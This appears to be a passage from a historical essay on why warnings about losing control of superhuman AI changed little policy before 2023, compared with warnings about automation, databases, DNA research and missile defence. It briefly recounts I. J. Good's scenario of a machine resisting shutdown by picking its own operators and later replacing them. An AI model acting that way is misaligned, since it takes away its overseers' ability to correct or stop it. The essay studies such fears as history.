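Before Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther in August 1949, he had already approached other people in the unions. The historian Noble, in *Forces of Production*, describes how General Electric twice invited Wiener that spring to talk to its engineers about automatic controls. He refused both times, but realised that others would talk even if he did not. He tried a union researcher he knew, and then an official of the typographers' union. Both approaches failed because the unions were too busy with their current struggles.

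Wiener asked Reuther for a policy on machines that would replace workers' judgement as well as their muscles, and suggested two. The union could start making the machines before the big companies did and keep the profits for labour, or it could try to suppress the idea completely. He promised to support either one without payment. He did not think he could hold the idea back by himself, because it was "very much in the air".

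Reuther telegraphed within days that he was deeply interested. The copies of their letters in the Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) run from 1949 to 1952. According to Triclot's *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, the two men considered setting up a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists to deal with technological change, but nothing came of it. A powerful man had heard Wiener out, but no policy followed. Wiener's letter was entirely about jobs, and he did not ask Reuther to do anything about machines that people could not control.

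### Congress takes up jobs

In April 1955 the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions with Reuther as its president, held a conference on automation. According to a review of the conference papers on the Marxists Internet Archive, its main purpose was to press the U.S. Congress to investigate the subject. Congress's Joint Committee on the Economic Report had appointed a subcommittee to do so three weeks before the conference, according to the committee's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955).

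Over nine days, the subcommittee questioned more than twenty union leaders, company presidents, officials and scientists. Time's *The Full Measure* reports that Reuther described an engine-block line where 41 workers did work that had once taken 117, and warned of mass unemployment if the government did not plan ahead.

None of the witnesses, including the union leaders, opposed automation. The subcommittee saw no need for a broad new law, because the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the government to keeping employment high. It recommended better schools and help for towns with lasting unemployment, and thought employers should pay for retraining out of what the machines saved them. Although the inquiry had started with the fear of too few jobs, the subcommittee was most disturbed by a shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled workers, since it had heard that Russia was producing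 engineers nearly twice as fast.

The inquiries dealt with civilian employment, so they touched on military uses of automation only indirectly. They were therefore unlikely to consider Wiener's best example of losing control, which was a war game.

In 1962, Congress passed a law to retrain workers whose skills automation had made obsolete. Nothing shows that Wiener's warning led to this, but the law was the kind of response he had wanted. Worry about automation still kept growing, and McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" in the press and among the public in the mid-1960s.

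### The Triple Revolution and the commission

On 22 March 1964 about thirty writers, academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". They included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. The three revolutions were in automation, weapons and civil rights. The group argued that machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with very little human labour, so people could no longer depend on jobs for income. They asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

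That August, Johnson signed a law creating a national commission on automation. The memorandum may have added to the pressure for one, but it did not start the process. The Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) lists four proposals for a commission or something similar, all of which senators had introduced before 22 March, the earliest in July 1963.

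The earliest proposal, from Senator Jacob Javits of New York, would have asked the commission to look ten years ahead and consider how new technology would affect employment, as well as "communities, families, social structure, and human values". That brief could easily have covered whether to let a computer act as a judge, but Javits did not ask the commission to consider whether people would be able to correct the machines.

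The New York Review of Books described the commission's purpose as exorcising "the specter of technological unemployment". Its fourteen members included Reuther and Thomas Watson, the head of IBM. The threat faded while they worked. According to Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog, unemployment fell from about 5.0% when Johnson created the commission to 3.8% when it reported in February 1966. The report came seventeen years after Wiener guessed, in 1949, that a crisis was bound to come in ten to twenty years.

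In its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It thought unemployment depended mainly on whether total spending in the economy grew fast enough. It still recommended a minimum income for families, public jobs for people who could not find other work, and two more years of free education. The income proposal was close to what the Triple Revolution group had asked for. In 1970 the House of Representatives passed President Nixon's version of it, but the Senate did not.

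The commission did not take up loss of control, although Good published his paper on the ultraintelligent machine while the commission was sitting. In a 1970 paper quoted in lukeprog's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Good called for an association to consider such machines and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. He thought switching off the power might not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots.

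Nobody started the association. The nearest thing was Michie's meeting in Italy two years later, where the participants decided it was too early to act. American AI researchers founded an association in 1979, but its main purpose was to promote the field.

### Computers and nuclear weapons

In the 1980s a group of computer scientists did get a hearing about control, because they were talking about nuclear war. In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which paid for much of America's AI research, announced a Strategic Computing Plan. The agency planned to spend $600 million over five years on projects including a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles.

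Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman replied on behalf of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group based in California. Computers and People (1985) reprinted their assessment. They objected to relying on AI for critical decisions, though they did not oppose military projects as such or doubt that AI was a powerful technology.

DARPA's planners had reasoned that battles were getting too fast for people and too unpredictable for existing computers, so the country needed much better computers. For defence against nuclear missiles, they expected "almost complete reliance" on automated systems. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman answered that there might be no reliable way to make such decisions, with or without computers. Missile warning systems regularly gave false alarms, including one caused by a moonrise and another by a flock of geese. A failing chip had added nonexistent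 missiles to a message, and an operator had once loaded a training tape onto the wrong drive, so the system reported a simulation as a real attack. Each time, people with common sense had stepped in before anyone fired.

They did not think programmers could write that common sense into a machine. Someone giving a friend directions to a house does not mention fallen trees or flat tires, because the friend will know what to do, and nobody can list in advance everything a person may need to know. This part of their argument was good in 1985, but it depends on how capable machines are. Their argument about time does not depend on that, because nobody can check the reasons of even a sensible system if it has to fire within a minute or two. Wiener had made the same point with his example of a driver who brakes after hitting the wall.

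Some senators felt the same way. In April 1984 DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, and President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, told them that a laser in space might have to attack Soviet missiles so quickly that a computer would make the decision. Paul Tsongas of Massachusetts asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision-making process. Keyworth said he certainly hadn't. When Joseph Biden of Delaware, the future president, asked them to suppose the president made a mistake, Cooper suggested they might have the technology "so he couldn't make a mistake". Biden replied that he did not want Cooper running the programme.

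DARPA went ahead with the Strategic Computing Plan despite the critics, spending about a billion dollars on it over ten years. It cut back the AI work in the late 1980s largely because the results were disappointing. But in December 1987 Congress barred federal agencies from developing any system that could shoot down missiles soon after launch without a human decision to fire. This was almost exactly what Tsongas and Biden had wanted, though nothing shows that the computer scientists brought it about.

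Later rules were looser. In 2012 the Pentagon told designers of autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but did not define "appropriate". In 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

### A clause in a nanotechnology law

Joy's essay had made self-copying machines a public issue, and in April 2003 the House Science Committee held a hearing on what nanotechnology might do to society. The witnesses included Ray Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, suggested that panels of ordinary citizens discuss the technology. He was wary of leaving the discussion to professional ethicists, who in his experience rarely said no.

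President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act on 3 December. Congress required the national research programme to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the use of nanotechnology in enhancing human intelligence and in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Congress also took up Winner's suggestion of citizens' panels.

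This phrase is remarkable for a 2003 law, but Congress was less interested in AI than it suggests. The clause covers superhuman AI only as something nanotechnology might help produce. It would not apply if a company built the same AI as ordinary software.

Congress also asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether the country needed standards or guidelines for nanotechnology. Congress's list of subjects included self-replicating machines and AI. The council's 2006 report mostly called for more research on whether very small particles harm people or the environment. That was sensible, since companies were already selling products containing them. The government paid for university centres to study nanotechnology and society, but no agency made a rule about AI in response to the clause.

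### The AI researchers look for themselves

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was president of the American AI association, asked a panel of colleagues to examine the long-term future of the field, including the fear of losing control of AI. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, chosen because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for DNA experiments.

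The AI researchers proposed no rules. They doubted Good's warning of an intelligence explosion and suggested explaining to the public why scientists felt fairly comfortable. But they in effect accepted a mild version of Wiener's warning, agreeing that more research on how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems would be worthwhile, so that there would be fewer surprises.

The panel had no money to hand out. In 2014 Horvitz and his wife paid for a study at Stanford University that is supposed to produce a report on AI every five years for a century. The first report, in 2016, found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humankind.

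In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with dangers to humanity, made the next request in an open letter published after a conference in Puerto Rico. Thousands of people signed it, including many leading AI researchers. Its central sentence was "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", roughly what Wiener had told his audience in 1959. A longer document listed research questions, from unemployment and legal liability to keeping control of very capable machines.

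The letter called for research, not laws, and funding soon followed. Within days Elon Musk promised $10 million, and in July the institute announced grants of about $7 million for 37 projects. This required no government action. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) criticizes people for treating the dangers of superintelligence as a technical problem when they were also political. That criticism fits the letter. Researchers might learn how to make a machine do what its owner wants, but that would not settle what owners should be allowed to use it for.

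### The White House report of 2016

In 2016 President Obama's science office held public workshops on AI. That October a committee of officials published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. They described the intelligence explosion fairly, including the possibility that it would end in human extinction. They agreed with most experts in industry that machines with general intelligence were at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about them "should have little impact on current policy".

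Their main reason was that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the safety, security and privacy problems that AI was already causing, and pay for research on the more distant ones. This is a good argument for those measures, but it doesn't apply to measures that make sense only if the fears are justified. For example, an agreement with China to limit the most powerful systems would take years to negotiate, which would be wasted effort if such systems were harmless but might be the most important measure of all if they were dangerous.

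In case their forecast was wrong, the officials recommended that a group within the government watch for milestones in AI and report regularly to senior leaders, but Obama left office three months later.

On the same day that officials advised policymakers not to worry much about Good's intelligence explosion, the government published a research plan that gave more weight to such distant dangers. It called for work on systems that might improve themselves, ways to confine a system during testing, and how machines could learn human values. The plan set no budget. In 2017, though, DARPA started paying for research on AI systems that could explain their decisions, which the group in Italy would have recognised as their own idea.

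In September 2021 the British government said in its national AI strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's. It promised to assess the risk but set no restrictions. Five months earlier, the European Commission had proposed a law under which a person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to stop it, with a button if necessary. The Commission was thinking mainly of systems that sort job applicants or decide who gets credit, and its proposal had not become law by the end of 2022.

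### Whether "ignored" is the right word

Laws addressed some of the fears about freedom and about handing decisions to machines as early as the 1970s. In January 1978, less than two years after Weizenbaum's book, France forbade its courts to base a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. In 1995 the European Union extended the idea, with exceptions, to other important decisions. In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974, which followed an official report on computer databases, limited what federal agencies could do with their records about people.

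| Fear | Early official attention | Strongest action before 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will take people's jobs | Congressional hearings, 1955 | American retraining law, 1962 |
| Governments will misuse databases | American report on computer records, 1973 | Privacy Act, 1974 |
| Machines will judge people | French law, 1978 | European Union rules, 1995 |
| Machines will decide to fire weapons | Exchange with senators, 1984 | American missile defence law, 1987 |
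| Machines cleverer than people will escape control | American nanotechnology law, 2003 | Research grants |

Governments did not ignore the first four warnings. They do seem to have ignored the last one for about fifty years after Turing's talks, since apparently no official body answered him, Wiener or Good on the subject. After 2003, officials and AI researchers considered it several times, thought it improbable or far off, and recommended research. They may have been wrong, but they gave reasons, and anyone who disagrees has to answer those reasons rather than complain that nobody listened. Still, at the end of 2022 no country had a law that limited how capable an AI system could be or required its developer to show beforehand that people would be able to correct it.

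## Why the warnings changed so little

Before 2023, governments acted on several fears about machines but did almost nothing about the fear of losing control of machines cleverer than people. There are at least seven explanations for this. They could all be true, but each implies that warnings fail under different conditions.

### The seven explanations

Perhaps the warnings changed little because the machines were too weak. Michael Littman made much the same point with his remark about designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. If he was right, we would expect people to heed warnings about machines they can see working and ignore warnings about machines that nobody has built.

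Perhaps the warnings changed little because the people who gave them asked for nothing an official could grant. Turing made no request, and Good mainly wanted people to build the machine sooner. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that governments take up a problem when somebody has a proposal ready for it. On his view, a warning with a specific request should do better than an equally good warning without one.

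Vinge, Joy and Kaczynski disagreed about much, but they all thought competitors had too much to gain from going ahead. If funders, armed forces and companies kept the warnings from having much effect, warnings should fail where restraint would be expensive, and there should be some record of these groups resisting.

Powell puts much of the blame on researchers, who saw the risks in 1972 but put off dealing with them. If Powell is right, we would expect that officials who asked researchers for advice were told it was too early to act, and that officials in other fields acted when researchers told them to.

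Some people think the warnings changed little because the subject sounded too much like science fiction, or because the people giving them were too odd. *Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy, studies experts who were ignored. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) lists "Outlandishness" and "Off-Putting Personality" among the factors the book considers. If these factors matter much, a respected person with a sober subject should get a better hearing.

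AI researchers' missed forecasts may also have damaged the field's credibility. If so, officials would have listened until the late 1960s, when the first forecasts came due, and stopped afterwards.

The last explanation is that Kaczynski's violence discredited the warnings. Joy hinted at this when he wished that readers could tell his words from Kaczynski's. If this explanation is right, the warnings should have had more influence before the bombings than after them.

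### What the dates rule out

Turing gave his talks in 1951, Wiener's lecture appeared in 1960 and Good's paper in 1965. Kaczynski's first bomb exploded in 1978, and the public did not learn what he wanted until 1995. His violence may have put some people off the subject, but it cannot explain why officials ignored the early warnings. Official interest in loss of control grew a little after the manifesto appeared. Joy quoted Kaczynski at length in 2000, and three years later Congress mentioned superhuman AI in a law.

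The missed forecasts also came too late to explain why officials ignored the early warnings. Herbert Simon's prediction about chess was supposed to come true by 1967, and the one attributed to Marvin Minsky by 1978. Officials had already passed over Turing, Wiener and Good by 1967, during the field's most hopeful years. Missed forecasts may have mattered more in the 1970s and 1980s, but they also showed that the machines were weak, so it is hard to separate the effect of lost trust from that of weak machines. By 2016, at least, the White House committee trusted AI experts enough to adopt their view that general intelligence was decades away.

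Wiener's case helps test whether people ignored the warnings because of who gave them. When he warned about jobs in 1949, the president of the car workers' union replied by telegram within days. When he warned about control in 1960, he got a rebuttal from Arthur Samuel and, it seems, no answer from any official. If Wiener's manner had put people off, it should have hurt both warnings. The subject may still have sounded outlandish, but an association with fiction does not always harm a warning, as some biologists found in the 1970s.

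### The biologists' pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could turn human cells cancerous in a laboratory dish. Robert Pollack, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, worried that the altered bacteria might infect laboratory workers. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, so he put off the experiment.

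By the summer of 1973, other researchers had found a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) quotes one scientist's reaction at a conference that June, "Well, now we can put together any DNAs we want to." The organisers found half an hour for the subject on the last morning, after many people had gone home. Those who remained agreed to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to form a committee.

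By then Berg's decision to hold back had begun to look pointless, because other scientists were asking for materials to do the kind of experiment he had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalls in Time's *Doomsday*. His committee met for a day in April 1974, and its letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July.

The letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new kinds of antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The letter also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to study the hazards and draft guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Berg and his colleagues admitted they were worried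 about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". NIH had set up the committee by October.

Many scientists protested, but everyone seems to have observed the pause. One company that sold DNA-cutting enzymes even enclosed a notice telling buyers not to use them for the postponed experiments.

The meeting took place at Asilomar in February 1975, with 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Peterson reports that some scientists were reluctant to call any experiment hazardous in case the pause became permanent. Others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists did not seem to take the hazards seriously. According to Berg, the argument changed when someone suggested grading experiments by risk, with stricter precautions for riskier ones. These would range from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench in the lowest grade to working behind airlocks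 and showering on the way out in the highest. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, proposed breeding bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

On the last night, Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained what might happen to scientists and universities if somebody was harmed. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that his talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. They voted overwhelmingly to let the research resume under strict precautions, with a few experiments still off limits. James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed Berg's letter, voted against.

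NIH then had to turn the recommendations into usable rules. Its first full draft was so lenient that 48 biologists signed a protest, and the committee tightened it. NIH published the guidelines in the summer of 1976, just under two years after the letter. It had no legal power to regulate anyone, but it paid for most of the research and could withdraw its grants. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines, but apparently they did.

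As far as anyone can tell, the danger the biologists warned about was close to non-existent, and NIH relaxed the rules over the following years. The biologists were not foolish to raise the alarm, since even a small chance of an epidemic can justify a pause. But officials responded to their false alarm far faster than they ever responded to Wiener, so the speed of a response is a poor guide to whether a warning is right.

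The guidelines might not have done much good if the danger had been real. Grace asks readers to suppose that organisms escape about once a month and that precautions halve the risk. The precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but they would only delay the destruction of civilisation by about a month if the organism were capable of it.

### Something definite to stop

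The biologists' case differs from the machine case in many ways. Grace lists eleven factors that participants or observers thought important at Asilomar, including the small size of the field, the help of funders, and the fear of lawsuits and legislation. The list also includes *The Andromeda Strain*, a story about a deadly organism from space, because it fed public fear of the research. But nobody can tell from a single success which of these factors made the difference.

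AI research was also a small field in 1972, and government agencies paid for much of it, so they could have attached conditions to their grants as NIH did for recombinant DNA research. Leading researchers met to discuss the dangers of AI at Villa Serbelloni that year and at Asilomar itself in 2009, but neither meeting produced any rules.

The AI researchers could not point to a dangerous experiment that somebody was about to do. Berg knew which experiments his colleagues were planning, so he could name the ones he wanted them to postpone. Nobody in 1965 could have done the same for ultraintelligent machines, because nobody knew how to build one.

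This suggests a way to refine the idea that machines were too weak. Officials did not need to see a working machine, let alone a harmful one. Nobody had shown that recombinant DNA was dangerous in 1974, and the missile defences that Congress restricted in 1987 had not been built, but in both cases somebody had a definite plan that other people could object to. Good had a definition and a forecast, but no such plan.

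The warners asked for little partly because they did not know how the machines would work. But some requests did not depend on knowing this. In 1970 Good called for an association to discuss safeguards, which a dozen colleagues could easily have started. Powell reports that in November 1972 Michie recommended "auditing procedures for computer programs", and she mentions nobody who acted on this. Joy asked for treaties and inspections but never specified which research he wanted to stop. A definite request seems to help, but somebody must also be able and willing to grant it.

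Warnings about automation had all of these advantages. Reuther could tell Congress about a production line where machines had already replaced most of the workers. Unions and their allies could ask for retraining, public jobs or a guaranteed income. They also spoke for millions of voters who might lose their jobs. This last advantage is missing from the seven explanations, and it may be as important as any of them. A car worker knew that automation threatened him in particular, but no group had a special reason to complain about a machine escaping human control, because it would threaten everybody. Dworkin's talk at Asilomar probably worked because it gave the people in the room a personal reason to worry.

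### Putting things off, and profiting from them

Researchers told officials that it was too early to act, most clearly in 2016. But the biologists also put off distant problems. They kept biological warfare and the genetic engineering of human beings out of the Asilomar discussions. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that they had spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they were busy with what was already possible.

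That makes the AI researchers of 1972 look less unusual. Most of the people Michie surveyed that year thought human-level machines were decades away, and the biologists might well have dismissed a danger that remote. Delay by researchers therefore helps explain why the warnings changed so little after 1972, but it was probably more a result of those long forecasts than a separate cause. It can't explain the earlier period, because there is no sign that officials asked researchers about Good's paper or Wiener's lecture.

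The explanation based on profit and military advantage has a similar problem. Nobody proposed restricting machine intelligence in the 1950s and 1960s, so commercial and military interests had no proposal to defeat. Their influence is easier to see after 1983, when DARPA continued its Strategic Computing Plan despite the computer scientists' objections.

The biologists accepted rules, but their interests affected which ones. NIH was paying for the research it was supposed to restrain. The scientists wanted to get back to work and keep Congress out, and writing their own guidelines let them do both. When members of Congress proposed laws on the subject, scientists lobbied against the bills, and none passed. Pollack thought a "shade" comes over people's eyes when the danger is in their own work, and he suspected he would have explained away his worries too.

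It also helped that few companies were involved yet. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the organisers' statement, reported that the new techniques had not yet been put to practical use. But Stanford had applied for a patent the previous November, and Genentech, the first company built on the method, opened in 1976. Berg told Grace that people later lost interest in a ban because of the prospect of commercial products. He advised scientists to reach an understanding with the public before companies become involved. On this evidence, profit better explains why restrictions are hard to impose once an industry exists than why nobody discussed them beforehand.

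### Theories of public attention

Political scientists have tried to explain more generally why some problems get attention. In an essay about the environment, Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that the problem can be solved. Next, people gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Their interest then fades, often because another problem has come along. Finally, the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

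The automation panic of the 1960s fits Downs's theory fairly well, with alarm, a commission and then boredom. But the public may have lost interest mainly because unemployment fell, not because people had realized what a solution would require. The fear of losing control never got beyond the first stage before 2023, and the theory was not really meant for it. Downs was writing about problems such as poverty, which already hurt a minority while most people are comfortable. He thought conditions were usually at their worst before the public noticed, but nothing had yet gone badly wrong with intelligent machines.

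Downs suggests one reason the neglect lasted. He argued that agencies and programmes set up during a burst of alarm usually survive it, so a problem that has already caused alarm gets more attention afterwards than one that has not. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of his idea, found that government reorganisations came at the peak of public concern or just after it. NIH's committee on recombinant DNA outlasted the fear that led to it. Loss of control had never caused a public alarm of that kind, so no office had the job of thinking about it.

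Kingdon's theory is more useful for explaining why two similar warnings have different results. He described three "streams" that run more or less separately: problems competing for attention, proposals that people have worked out, and the political mood. Now and then a "policy window" opens, and somebody who has been pushing for change can bring the three together. Berg did this in the biologists' case. The problem was the planned experiments, the proposal was a pause followed by guidelines, and the politics included a public that had become suspicious of scientists during the Vietnam War.

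A chance to pass a law on one subject may also let legislators add something on another. By 2003 Congress was already writing a law to fund nanotechnology, so adding a few words about superhuman AI took almost no effort. That would explain how those words got into an American law when hardly anyone in Washington was worried about superhuman AI.

It is rather easy to explain things this way, though, because one can nearly always find a missing stream when a warning fails. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 334 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the theory, but they report complaints that researchers use the same words without agreeing on what they mean. It is safer to treat the theory as a list of things to look for than as proof that any one of them was decisive.

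Clarke and Eddy studied warnings by comparing experts who had foreseen disasters, such as Ivor van Heerden, who calculated that the levees of New Orleans could not withstand a hurricane as strong as Katrina. In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke says people ignore such experts because the disaster has never happened before, other experts disagree, responsibility is spread among several people, or the remedy is something the decision-maker hates, such as a tax.

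The first three reasons fit Wiener and Good well. No machine had ever escaped control, Samuel disagreed in print, and no government department was responsible for the subject. But these reasons would fit a crank equally well, since an imaginary disaster has also never happened before. Clarke distinguishes good warners from cranks by whether they are recognised experts, have data and invite others to prove them wrong. Wiener and Good were experts, but they could hardly have had data about machines that did not exist. A careful official who applied Clarke's test in 1965 would probably have put Good's paper aside.

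### The warners people remember

Clarke says he became interested in the subject because investigators so often find, after a disaster, that somebody saw it coming. In The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, however, a reader named Ralph Gonzalez points out that he could start a blog for every major city in the world and predict an economic collapse in each. He would be right about a few of them, but that wouldn't make him a genius.

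Histories of early AI warnings suffer from selection bias. People read Butler, Wiener and Good today because machine intelligence became important, and they rarely look up warnings about technologies that didn't. Suppose there were 200 warnings about new technologies, 20 of them about technologies that later became important, and officials ignored 90% of warnings whatever the subject. A historian who studies only the important technologies will find that officials ignored 18 of 20 warnings, and may conclude that they ignore people with foresight in particular. But officials also ignored 162 of the other 180, which is the same rate, so the historian has found only that officials ignore most warnings.

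Starting from disasters adds another bias, because a warning that people heed in time may leave no disaster to investigate. Bayesian Investor found an exception in Clarke and Eddy's chapter on the tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. Officials had believed at least one person who warned that the usual precautions were too weak, so another nuclear site was properly protected. The reviewer, who invests for a living, adds that thousands of people warn about particular companies and that the ones who turn out to be right look much like the rest.

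AI has become important since Wiener warned about it, but people have not lost control of their machines in the way he feared. It is too early to say that events proved him right, as they did van Heerden.

A better method would be to collect warnings before knowing how they turned out, or at least to look for cases that resemble the AI one. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) tried the second approach, looking for people who had acted on an unfamiliar danger about fifteen years or more ahead, when few eminent scientists were worried. The best example was the physicist Leo Szilard, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before anyone discovered fission. The British War Office turned down his request to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936. The other examples were two more of Szilard's efforts and a novel by H. G. Wells.

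Successful pauses are also rare. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, an admittedly quick survey, counts at least two "Asilomars", on DNA and on deliberately cooling the climate, along with several other contenders. If the biologists were unusual in acting early on an unfamiliar danger, the neglect of Wiener's and Good's warnings needs less explanation than people tend to think.

### How the explanations compare

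Until about 1970, the warnings were neglected mostly because nobody had a definite plan to build a dangerous machine, which also explains much of the warners' vagueness about what they wanted. After that, researchers' advice to wait and the growing value of the technology became more important reasons.

| Explanation | Cases that support it | Cases that count against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
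| Machines were too weak | Automation got a commission, while Good got no official answer | Congress restricted missile defences that nobody had built | Well supported, if "too weak" means that nobody had a definite plan to object to |
| Warners made no request that officials could grant | Berg's letter, the retraining law of 1962 | Good's proposed association | Well supported as part of the cause |
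| Funders, armed forces and firms gained from going ahead | DARPA's plan of 1983 | NIH restrained research that it was paying for | Well supported after 1983, weak before |
| Researchers put the question off | Villa Serbelloni in 1972, the White House report of 2016 | Officials ignored Turing, Wiener and Good without asking researchers | Well supported after 1972, but partly a result of distant forecasts |
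| The subject or the warners seemed odd | No clear case | Wiener's warning about jobs, *The Andromeda Strain* | Only plausible |
| Missed forecasts had cost the field its credibility | Possibly the 1970s and 1980s | Neglect began before the forecasts fell due | Only plausible, and only for later neglect |
| Violence had tainted the cause | No clear case | Neglect began before 1978, and Congress mentioned superhuman AI in 2003 | Ruled out for the early neglect, unproven afterwards |

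## Whether violence discredits a warning, and whether warnings lead to violence

Kaczynski's bombings cannot explain why officials ignored the earlier warnings from Turing, Wiener and Good, but they may have hurt later ones. Since April 2026, when somebody threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, people have argued more about whether warnings about AI drive some of those who believe them to violence. The two questions need different evidence, because a warning can lead to violence that the public soon forgets, or lose credibility over violence it did not cause.

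### What the bombs did for Kaczynski's subject

One view is that Kaczynski made his subject hard to discuss. Anyone who agreed with part of the manifesto had to begin by condemning its author, as Joy did, and readers might still associate them with him.

Kaczynski argued instead that nobody would have published or remembered his essay without the violence. He was probably right about publication, since no newspaper would have printed an unknown former mathematician's essay in full. But violence was not needed to spread the ideas, since Ellul and Wiener had found plenty of readers for most of them without it. The passage on intelligent machines also troubled Joy before he learned who had written it.

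The success of Joy's essay is evidence against the claim that the subject became untouchable. Defenders of the claim can reply that the damage would be hard to see, because a researcher who dropped the subject in 1996 to avoid sounding like the Unabomber would have left no paper for historians to find. But it is equally possible that there were no such researchers.

### Radical flanks

Social scientists have studied the more general question of how a movement's extreme wing affects support for its moderates, and they call this influence the radical flank effect. The extremists might make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look dangerous.

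In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. In two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, people read about both groups, and the researchers varied the radical group's aims and tactics. Radical tactics increased support for the moderates by making them seem less extreme in comparison. Radical aims alone did not have this effect. The tactics included property damage and violence, but reading a short description of a group is very different from hearing that a real bomber has killed again.

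In 2024 Markus Ostarek and colleagues published a study of protests by Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked a busy motorway around London. They surveyed the same people before and after the protests. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The study is more realistic than an experiment, but it is weaker evidence of cause because the researchers did not randomly assign who would hear about the protests. It also covers only disruption, since Just Stop Oil delayed drivers but did not try to kill anyone.

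A 2006 article by the political scientist Max Abrahms is more relevant to killing. He compared what terrorist groups said they wanted with what they got. The groups seldom achieved their political aims, and those that mainly attacked civilians did worse than those that mainly attacked soldiers. Abrahms thought this was because people judge a group's aims by what it does. If a group kills civilians, he argued, the public concludes that it wants to destroy their society, whatever it says, and sees no point in making concessions.

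In Kaczynski's case the public would have been right, because he did want to destroy their society. Abrahms's explanation is therefore a good reason to think bombs could not win him concessions. It applies less to people like Joy, who shared one of his worries but none of his aims.

These studies also assume a movement that includes moderates. In 1995 no organisation of any size was campaigning about the loss of control of intelligent machines, so Kaczynski had no such group to disgrace or to make look reasonable by comparison. The moderates who did suffer were environmentalists, because commentators took him for one of them.

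In 2012 the Heartland Institute, a Chicago think tank that plays down the danger of climate change, used Kaczynski in the same way. It put up a billboard with his photograph and a caption that had him say he believed in global warming and ask whether the reader did too. This is guilt by association. A murderer's belief in a claim would count against it only if murderers were especially likely to be wrong about such things, and millions of people who had never hurt anyone also believed in global warming, including nearly all the scientists who studied it.

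The billboard did more harm to Heartland than to climate science. The institute soon took it down, and some donors withdrew their support. Trying to discredit a warning by pointing to its worst believer can fail when the public already knows of many respectable people who believe it. A warning with few known supporters is probably easier to discredit this way, and for most of its history the warning about machines had very few.

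### Who took up Kaczynski's ideas

Some of Kaczynski's readers tried to imitate him. In 2011 a Mexican group called ITS (the Spanish initials for "Individuals Tending towards the Wild") injured academics with a parcel bomb at a university near Mexico City. The group attacked people connected with nanotechnology, and its early statements borrowed heavily from the manifesto. But even these, his closest imitators, did not follow him for long. Kaczynski criticised the group, and it later gave up on revolution altogether and came to celebrate killing people more or less at random.

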